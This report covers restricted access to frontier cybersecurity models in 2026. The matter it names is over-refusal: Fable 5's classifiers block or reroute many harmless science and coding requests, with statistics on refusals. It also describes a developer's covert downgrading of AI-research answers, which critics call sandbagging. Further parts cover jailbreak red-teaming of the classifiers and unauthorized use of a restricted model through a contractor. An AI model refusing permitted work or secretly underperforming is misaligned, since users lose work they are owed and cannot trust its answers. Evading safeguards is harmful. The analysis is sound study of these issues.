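The reports also varied in quality. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that share includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those an attacker couldn't normally reach. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without such a review.

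Around September, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared Claude's severity ratings with those of project maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and a public ledger that listed 202 fixes when the dashboard showed 421. Maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had received five findings, one of which was a genuine vulnerability. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data, but Garrity worked from Anthropic's published records and still called AI tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

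Bruce Schneier was harsher, complaining in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The British test doesn't settle this, because it measured attacks on a simulated network rather than searches for unknown flaws. Mozilla's results are better evidence against him, though they compare Mythos only with an older Claude model.

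Anthropic says that public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Customers of its Claude Security product used one of these models, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Although Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, this was more than the number of known repairs that had by then resulted from Mythos Preview's reports to volunteers. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers repairing their own code. Glasswing's partners could also repair their own code, so their head start was probably worth more than the open-source figures suggest.

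### How Anthropic chose partners, and who was left out

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations, bringing the total to about 200. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access.

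Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how it had applied these criteria. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organizations had by then spent two months lobbying for access.

When only a few organizations can have access, it makes sense to choose partners by how many people an attack on them could affect, because one repair at Microsoft protects millions of customers. But small firms then rarely qualify, however much their customers depend on them. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate program, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups at launch. Maintainers without access still had to handle the reports the model produced.

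In April, when only some US banks had the model, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that "all relevant institutions should have access" to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). A week later, the central bank's chief supervisor said that European banks needed the model to protect themselves against attacks using similar models (Reuters, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). The European Parliament scheduled a hearing for May 6, but Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice (Banking Exchange, *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*).

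In late April the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, about 70 more than already had it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials doubted Anthropic had enough computing capacity and that the NSA was among the existing users. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About a month later it added twice as many organizations as in the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic ran the program, but the government seems to have influenced at least its timing.

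The June expansion included some of the critics. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO received access. All the countries named in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* were friendly to the United States. Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reports that British banks still had no access in mid-July, when a government adviser called this a reason for Britain to build its own AI. In the 1990s, German banks could buy stronger encryption at home, but it is much harder for a country to develop a competing frontier model.

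Anthropic answered that it intended to expand much further abroad, and that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. In October it moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of a broader scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic reviews applications for that tier together with the US government. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest tier.

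### Unauthorized use of the preview

About two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group was using Mythos Preview without permission. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group had gained access on launch day through an outside contractor's environment. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

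Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The claims about how long the group used the model, and for what, come from Bloomberg's reporting. If they are correct, Anthropic's monitoring failed to shut the group out for two weeks, even though every request went through servers it controlled. The accounts describe people using the model, not copying it, so Anthropic could still cut them off, whereas the US government could not cut off PGP's users once the software was on a server abroad.

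### The condition for wider release

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. In a general release, it would block requests that almost never have a legitimate purpose, such as writing a computer worm, and many or most requests for risky work that defenders sometimes need, such as developing exploits.

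On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It repeated this on June 2 and added that making safeguards both strong and precise would be hard. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, and offered Mythos Preview users an upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5.

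## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had said it would be hard to make safeguards for such a model both strong and precise, and it chose strong ones that also stopped many harmless requests. At first, only members of Project Glasswing could use the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

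Anthropic charged the same for both versions, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Approved users had safeguards lifted only for their own field. For example, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how soon the company began selling a public version after limiting such a model to a handful of organizations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) partly explains this speed. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. It also decided to block far more than it thought dangerous.

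### How Fable handles a request

In Anthropic's own apps, a request to Fable 5 went through these steps:

1. Classifiers checked the request before it reached Fable. They could also step in if an answer looked harmful.
2. If the classifiers found nothing, Fable answered. Anthropic said that its performance was then effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.
3. If they flagged the request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice.

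Developers using the API got a refusal instead, unless they had turned on fallback themselves. The notice was also easier to miss in some products. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

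The classifiers covered three subjects. In cybersecurity, they screened for attempts to write exploits and for other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network or moving from one machine to the next. Fable made no progress on such tasks when Anthropic tested it without trying to evade the classifiers.

In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the model had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialized protein models did, without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

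The remaining subject was distillation. Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. The day after the launch, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that a further restriction, on AI research, applied without notice to users.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful security requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find the flaws in a piece of software. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

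A wide margin helps a classifier miss fewer harmful requests and makes many jailbreaks less useful. A minor jailbreak may unblock something inside the margin, such as a routine debugging task, while the dangerous abilities stay blocked. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unblocks a class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including the one that led to the model's temporary shutdown.

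The safeguards mainly burden harmless users, who probably make up nearly everyone the classifiers flag. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is malicious and that the classifiers flag 4% of all sessions, including every malicious one. Out of 10,000 sessions, they would flag 400, and only one of those would be malicious. If better classifiers flagged only 1% of sessions and still caught every malicious one, 1 flagged session in 100 would be malicious.

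The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but whenever malicious use is rare, a flag is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. This is a good argument for fallback, because it is acceptable to give a wrongly flagged user a somewhat weaker answer, but not to ban them.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before the launch, Anthropic had testers attack the classifiers to look for weaknesses. Outsiders in a bug bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner sent single-message requests for help planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defenses, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them.

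Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute got further, making progress toward a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing. This makes the 1,000 hours less reassuring than they sound, because a determined attacker can keep trying for months. Anthropic thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect attackers before they used one on a large scale.

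The company also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than earlier public models did. But most of the tasks were simple, some as basic as encrypting files on a remote server, so the test measured how hard the classifiers were to bypass more than how much damage a bypass would do.

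As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, after tests by two outside organizations and automated testing by the security company Gray Swan.

### Thirty days of stored traffic

An attacker can spread a task over many requests, and classifiers that examine one conversation at a time may not detect the pattern. Anthropic therefore required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it.

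The retention rule affected business customers most, since consumer accounts already had a retention period. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the technology research firm Forrester, warned that the rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to store nothing, and that customers could not opt out. It also objected that companies now depended on safeguards whose scope and sensitivity Anthropic alone set, without any real public governance.

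Anthropic made concessions on much of this in September. The arrangement, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, leaves the stored data with the customer, who by default also does any human review. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention.

In June, Anthropic had presented retention as a defense against new kinds of attack, so it is a little surprising that the company waived the rule before the replacement was available. It may have decided that large, known companies were unlikely to attack. Losing their business would also have been expensive.

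### What the public tier lost

Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. Independent testers encountered it more often, probably because benchmarks contain more science and security questions than everyday use does.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, recorded fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. It included Opus 4.8's answers in the score, and Fable 5 still came first with 64.9, which was 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, Fable 5 refused 9% of them and still set a record of 53%.

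Vals AI, another testing firm, scored Fable 5 twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable's score on the firm's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

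The gap between the two GPQA scores is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, almost 38%. Someone asking such questions in Anthropic's app would hardly have noticed a difference, since Opus 4.8 answered most of them correctly. A developer who had not turned on fallback would have got no answer to more than a third of the questions. This was hard to see in the overall index because few of its tasks covered the blocked subjects.

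Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI on longer, multi-step tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and that the classifiers flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched models partway through a task. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed by itself, 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall for the two groups.

The switch to a weaker model probably accounts for most of Fable's drop, because the flagged tasks don't seem to have been harder than the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable had completed alone and 24.0% of the whole set.

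The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. Nobody outside the approved group could test Mythos 5 for comparison, and any score for Fable was valid only until Anthropic next adjusted the classifiers.

Anthropic has since published a few direct comparisons. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific computing in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Because the two versions are the same model, the safeguards presumably lowered Fable's score by about five points on the coding test and less than one point on the scientific one.

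### Narrower safeguards since August

For its first two months, Fable 5's safeguards blocked biology questions so broadly that the model was a poor choice for anyone who had one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

On August 7 Anthropic replaced that classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for what to block, sought comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the gain went to patients, students and clinicians, and the company admitted that Fable was still not usable for professional biology or drug development.

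Anthropic explained the remaining restriction using the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Such research is dual-use, meaning it can serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose, and a classifier often cannot determine which from the request alone.

Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifiers stricter in late June, when it added one that flagged more harmless coding requests. It loosened them with Fable 5.1, which the software company IntuitionLabs dates to September 1, and began to let the public model look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code.

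| Request | At launch in June | After the September release |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding symptoms, lab results or school biology | Usually Opus 4.8 | Usually Fable |
| Virology, toxicology or molecular design | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Looking for vulnerabilities in source code | Opus 4.8 | Fable |
| Writing exploits or testing a network by attacking it | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |

Anthropic also made distillation harder by limiting how new API accounts could edit the earlier parts of a conversation.

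Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe prompt by mistake (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Like the earlier figures of 85% and 60%, this is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers still flag a harmless request.

A flagged user may also lose more than before. Fable improved twice between June and November, but cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released stronger Opus models by then, but a fallback model works as a safeguard only if it lacks the abilities the company wants to withhold.

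Some evidence suggests that the biology safeguards restrict a real gain in capability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from Anthropic's system card in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scenarios. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. However, they rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

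### Getting approved for Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again sets the same price for both versions, a fifth lower than in June. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program.

The cyber program took its present form on October 6, when Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme that had lifted some safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that all of Anthropic's public models, not only Fable, block most security work. By October 6, some of Glasswing's partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

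The program has three levels of access, and Anthropic publishes the requirements for each:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
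| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because each review also involves the US government |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organization applying for Red Team access must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use, and provide evidence of its security work, such as certifications or past test reports. These rules should make it harder for outsiders to get in through a contractor, as a group reportedly did with Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic relies partly on the applicant's word for controls like background checks.

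Even after approval, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level, and warns that classifiers may sometimes block permitted work. A security firm needs a separate approval before it can use the models on behalf of clients. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

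This is a clear improvement on Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the members and did not name most of them. It is also more open than the 1997 exception for banks, which gave ordinary users with sensitive data no way to apply for strong encryption. An independent researcher can now apply to Anthropic in person and may hear back within two days. Anthropic still writes the criteria and judges the applications, though the government has a role at the highest level.

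Biologists waited longer for access than security teams did. In June Anthropic expected to admit some biologists within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government, and IntuitionLabs described the program as invitation-only. In November Anthropic was inviting organizations to apply.

Large companies have another way to use Mythos 5. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on its Enterprise plans could run the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. Limiting customers to this defensive task carries less risk than letting them prompt the model as they like. A similar product might suit open-source maintainers, who often need a repair more than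 they need a hacking tool. Alongside the announcement, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

On November 30 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's GovCloud, a cloud service for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) notes that these teams can use Mythos on data covered by ITAR, the arms-export regulations that restricted the sale of encryption software abroad until 1996.

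## Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it listed three subjects that the model's classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever an older model answered in Fable's place. It described a fourth restriction only in the 319-page system card. If someone asked for help building a cutting-edge language model, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling them. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that AI researchers began to protest within hours. The company gave up the secrecy the next day.

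### What Anthropic planned to weaken

The restriction applied to what Anthropic called frontier LLM (large language model) development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which prepare data and feed it to a model in the first main stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which splits training among many machines; and the design of accelerators, the specialized chips that AI runs on.

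Anthropic also named three ways to make the answers worse:

- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it, for example by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations while it works on an answer, to push the answer in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The provider can switch the extra set on for some requests and off for others.

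Anthropic disclosed in the revised card that early prototypes of these methods had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. It treated these failures as a possible sign of distress, but found no increase in such signs with the version it launched.

Anthropic had written that Fable would not switch models when it applied its hidden limits on AI research, so even a user who checked which model had answered would have found nothing unusual. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead described Fable as quietly passing requests to a lesser model.

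Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That average includes many people who never train a model, so the share might have been much higher for the affected organizations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and nearly all of the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, so the real share was probably lower.

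### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic worried that Fable would help other developers build models as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work against customers willing to break those terms.

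In the same card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, saw some tension between this conclusion and the restriction. They are compatible, since a speedup much smaller than a doubling could still help a competitor catch up.

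Anthropic explained the secrecy only when ending it, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notices stop, learning from each notice what the classifier catches. The provider therefore has to spend time making the safeguard robust, and usually has to block many harmless requests as well. Attackers learn much less from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic thought it could aim one at a narrow target and release Fable quickly, with very few mistakes.

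Anthropic also gave a national security reason after the protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimize their own chips. This explains why chip design was on the list, but it is a weaker reason to restrict American nonprofits that train models.

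### Three complaints

Critics complained that Anthropic was deceiving its users, that honest researchers could no longer rely on Fable, and that the company was holding back its competitors. A visible notice would address the deception and much of the unreliability, but it would not help the competitors.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, was mainly angry about the deception. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to block requests openly, as it did for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it had not done the same here.

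AI safety researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. They usually worry that a model might do it on its own initiative, but here the developer arranged it. This arrangement was also hard to reconcile with *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic describes the document as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so.

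*Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organization Forethought, concludes that the safeguard plausibly went against the constitution. The word "plausibly" seems fair because the constitution mainly guides training, whereas Anthropic applied the safeguard after training, to selected requests.

Mowshowitz agreed that the secrecy was a serious mistake but thought some of the critics overreacted. He pointed out that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways its users can't see, for example by training a model to avoid sexual or violent material. But such training shapes the model for everyone, so outside testers can measure its effects, whereas they would probably miss a safeguard that changed 3 answers in 10,000.

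The complaint about reliability came from people who were not trying to compete with Anthropic. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to questions about chip design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, explains that the problem extended beyond frontier companies because many safety researchers study how to train models differently, which is close to frontier development. When the writer asked friends in the field, almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

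Users also could not have reported mistakes made by an intervention they didn't know about, so Anthropic would have lost a source of feedback. Users had often complained when its earlier safeguards blocked harmless requests, and according to the post, those complaints made the classifiers more precise. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard later without outsiders noticing.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would also get worse help. Anthropic's examples were much narrower, but a biologist who trained large models could not have found out whether the safeguard applied to them.

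Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected on competitive grounds that Anthropic, which he considered the leading developer, would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening the model for everyone else. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the developer with the best model must not use it to build frontier AI but everyone else may. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This is wrong, because a competitor could use the best model to build a better one. But he was right that Anthropic's rule restricted everyone except Anthropic.

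Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He wrote that it supported the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, and a heading in its system card labels the limits "competitive use safeguards". This doesn't prove that the motive was commercial, and Mowshowitz thought it legitimate for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competing ones. But Anthropic had presented the limits as a safety measure, which made the company easy to criticize.

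### The reversal

On June 10 Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It revised the system card on June 11. Requests about frontier development would now get the same visible fallback as those about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The revised description gives no estimate of how much traffic the safeguard affects.

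Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect said it had felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder.

Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust more than restricted access would have. He could now test Fable in his own work and find out whether Anthropic was restricting him, which he found acceptable. But he wanted the company to verify the identities of academics and nonprofit researchers and give them the model without these safeguards. He argued that science advances when independent researchers evaluate one another's ideas, so a few companies can't advance it alone. Neither of Anthropic's access programs is for AI researchers.

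### When secrecy helps a restriction

Hiding a restriction makes it stronger if the people it targets would otherwise learn from each refusal. It is unclear whether secrecy would have worked against the best-funded of them. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected Chinese developers to recognize weakened answers within a few hours. Another replied that this might be hard for someone who had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research.

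If the second commenter was right, honest researchers would have found it just as hard, because they had never seen Fable's full ability either. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a third commenter was using Fable to check the mathematics of a machine-learning paper for possible errors when a fallback notice appeared. The commenter wrote that the work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the fallback otherwise.

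An undetected downgrade is especially harmful in research. If a researcher asks Fable to program two training methods and the safeguard weakens only one of the programs, the better method may appear worse when the researcher compares the results. A researcher who is notified of the downgrade can discard the comparison and have Opus 4.8 write both programs, but one who isn't may abandon a good idea. The harm is smaller where users can easily check an answer, for instance by timing a program that is supposed to be fast.

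The researcher can't assume that the safeguard caused every bad answer either. Suppose 5% of Fable's answers to hard questions would be bad without the safeguard, and the safeguard ruins every answer it affects. If it affects 0.03% of a user's requests, it causes fewer than 1 in 100 of the bad answers. If it affects 30%, it causes about 90 in 100. Both results depend on the invented 5%, but a user who doesn't know which rate applies to them can't tell whether to blame the safeguard or the idea for a bad answer.

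Anthropic made this uncertainty worse by publishing its policy but hiding the individual cases in which it applied. Users of the TEA1 radio cipher trusted it because nobody had told them about its short key. Anthropic's approach was more honest, but it gave every AI researcher a reason to distrust a disappointing answer. Mowshowitz argued that leaving users worried about hidden interference in 3% of requests is far worse than visibly downgrading 0.3% of them. His numbers are only illustrative, but a safeguard that rarely acted could still put many people off the model by causing such worry.

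The LessWrong post also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, if hidden ones are harder to get around. Fable could have appeared to search a program thoroughly while reporting only trivial flaws. One likely reason is that the cybersecurity classifiers have a wide safety margin, so they also flag harmless requests. If the safeguard had been hidden, a bank that asked Fable to check its own code would have concluded that the code was safe, even if it had serious flaws. Each missed request about AI training speeds up a competitor only slightly, so Anthropic could keep that safeguard narrow enough to hide.

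Forethought worries that companies could use the same methods to make a model less honest about a sensitive subject, or biased toward one company, and to do so only for a particular group or person. Governments could also pressure companies to do this. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, so that employees would have grounds to speak out about violations. It also proposes that outsiders eventually verify compliance.

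A pledge not to use undisclosed safeguards would not have prohibited Anthropic's, because Anthropic had disclosed it. Forethought therefore adds that companies must disclose such interventions prominently, not in a section of a system card that nobody knew about. Even then, users would know that some answers were worse but not which ones, unless each affected answer carried a notice.

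## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI already ran identity checks for security professionals, of the kind Nathan Lambert wanted for AI researchers. Its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and was open to organizations and individuals, including freelance researchers. Two months later, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations it had chosen.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a defender or an attacker, so the program considers who is asking.

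### Three levels in May 2026

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access on May 7:

| Level | Who could use it | Typical security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Ordinary programming and general defensive advice |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, analyzing malware, checking that a repair works |
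| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller approved group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorized test attacks |

OpenAI compared the access levels using two requests. The first was to write a working exploit for a published flaw. The public model refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions of the software, while the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit. The second request was to run the exploit against a live server. The version for verified defenders refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on a test machine and took control of it.

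The second request didn't show that the user had permission to attack that server. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied because OpenAI had already approved its users and made them responsible for staying within their authority. OpenAI said the program still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more capable than the public GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the British AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on expert-level exercises. OpenAI had therefore released a model of nearly the same ability as the one Anthropic was withholding, and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse.

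### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

At first, individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals from existing models, while more permissive models were available by invitation only. On April 14, OpenAI added higher levels of access and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for security work. This model could examine compiled software for flaws without the source code.

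OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which was a goal rather than a count of people enrolled. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organizations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Although the program was open to individuals, the first participants OpenAI named were mostly companies that would have had little trouble getting access anywhere.

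In June OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. On August 10 it reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and test attacks. Red customers got a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

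| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

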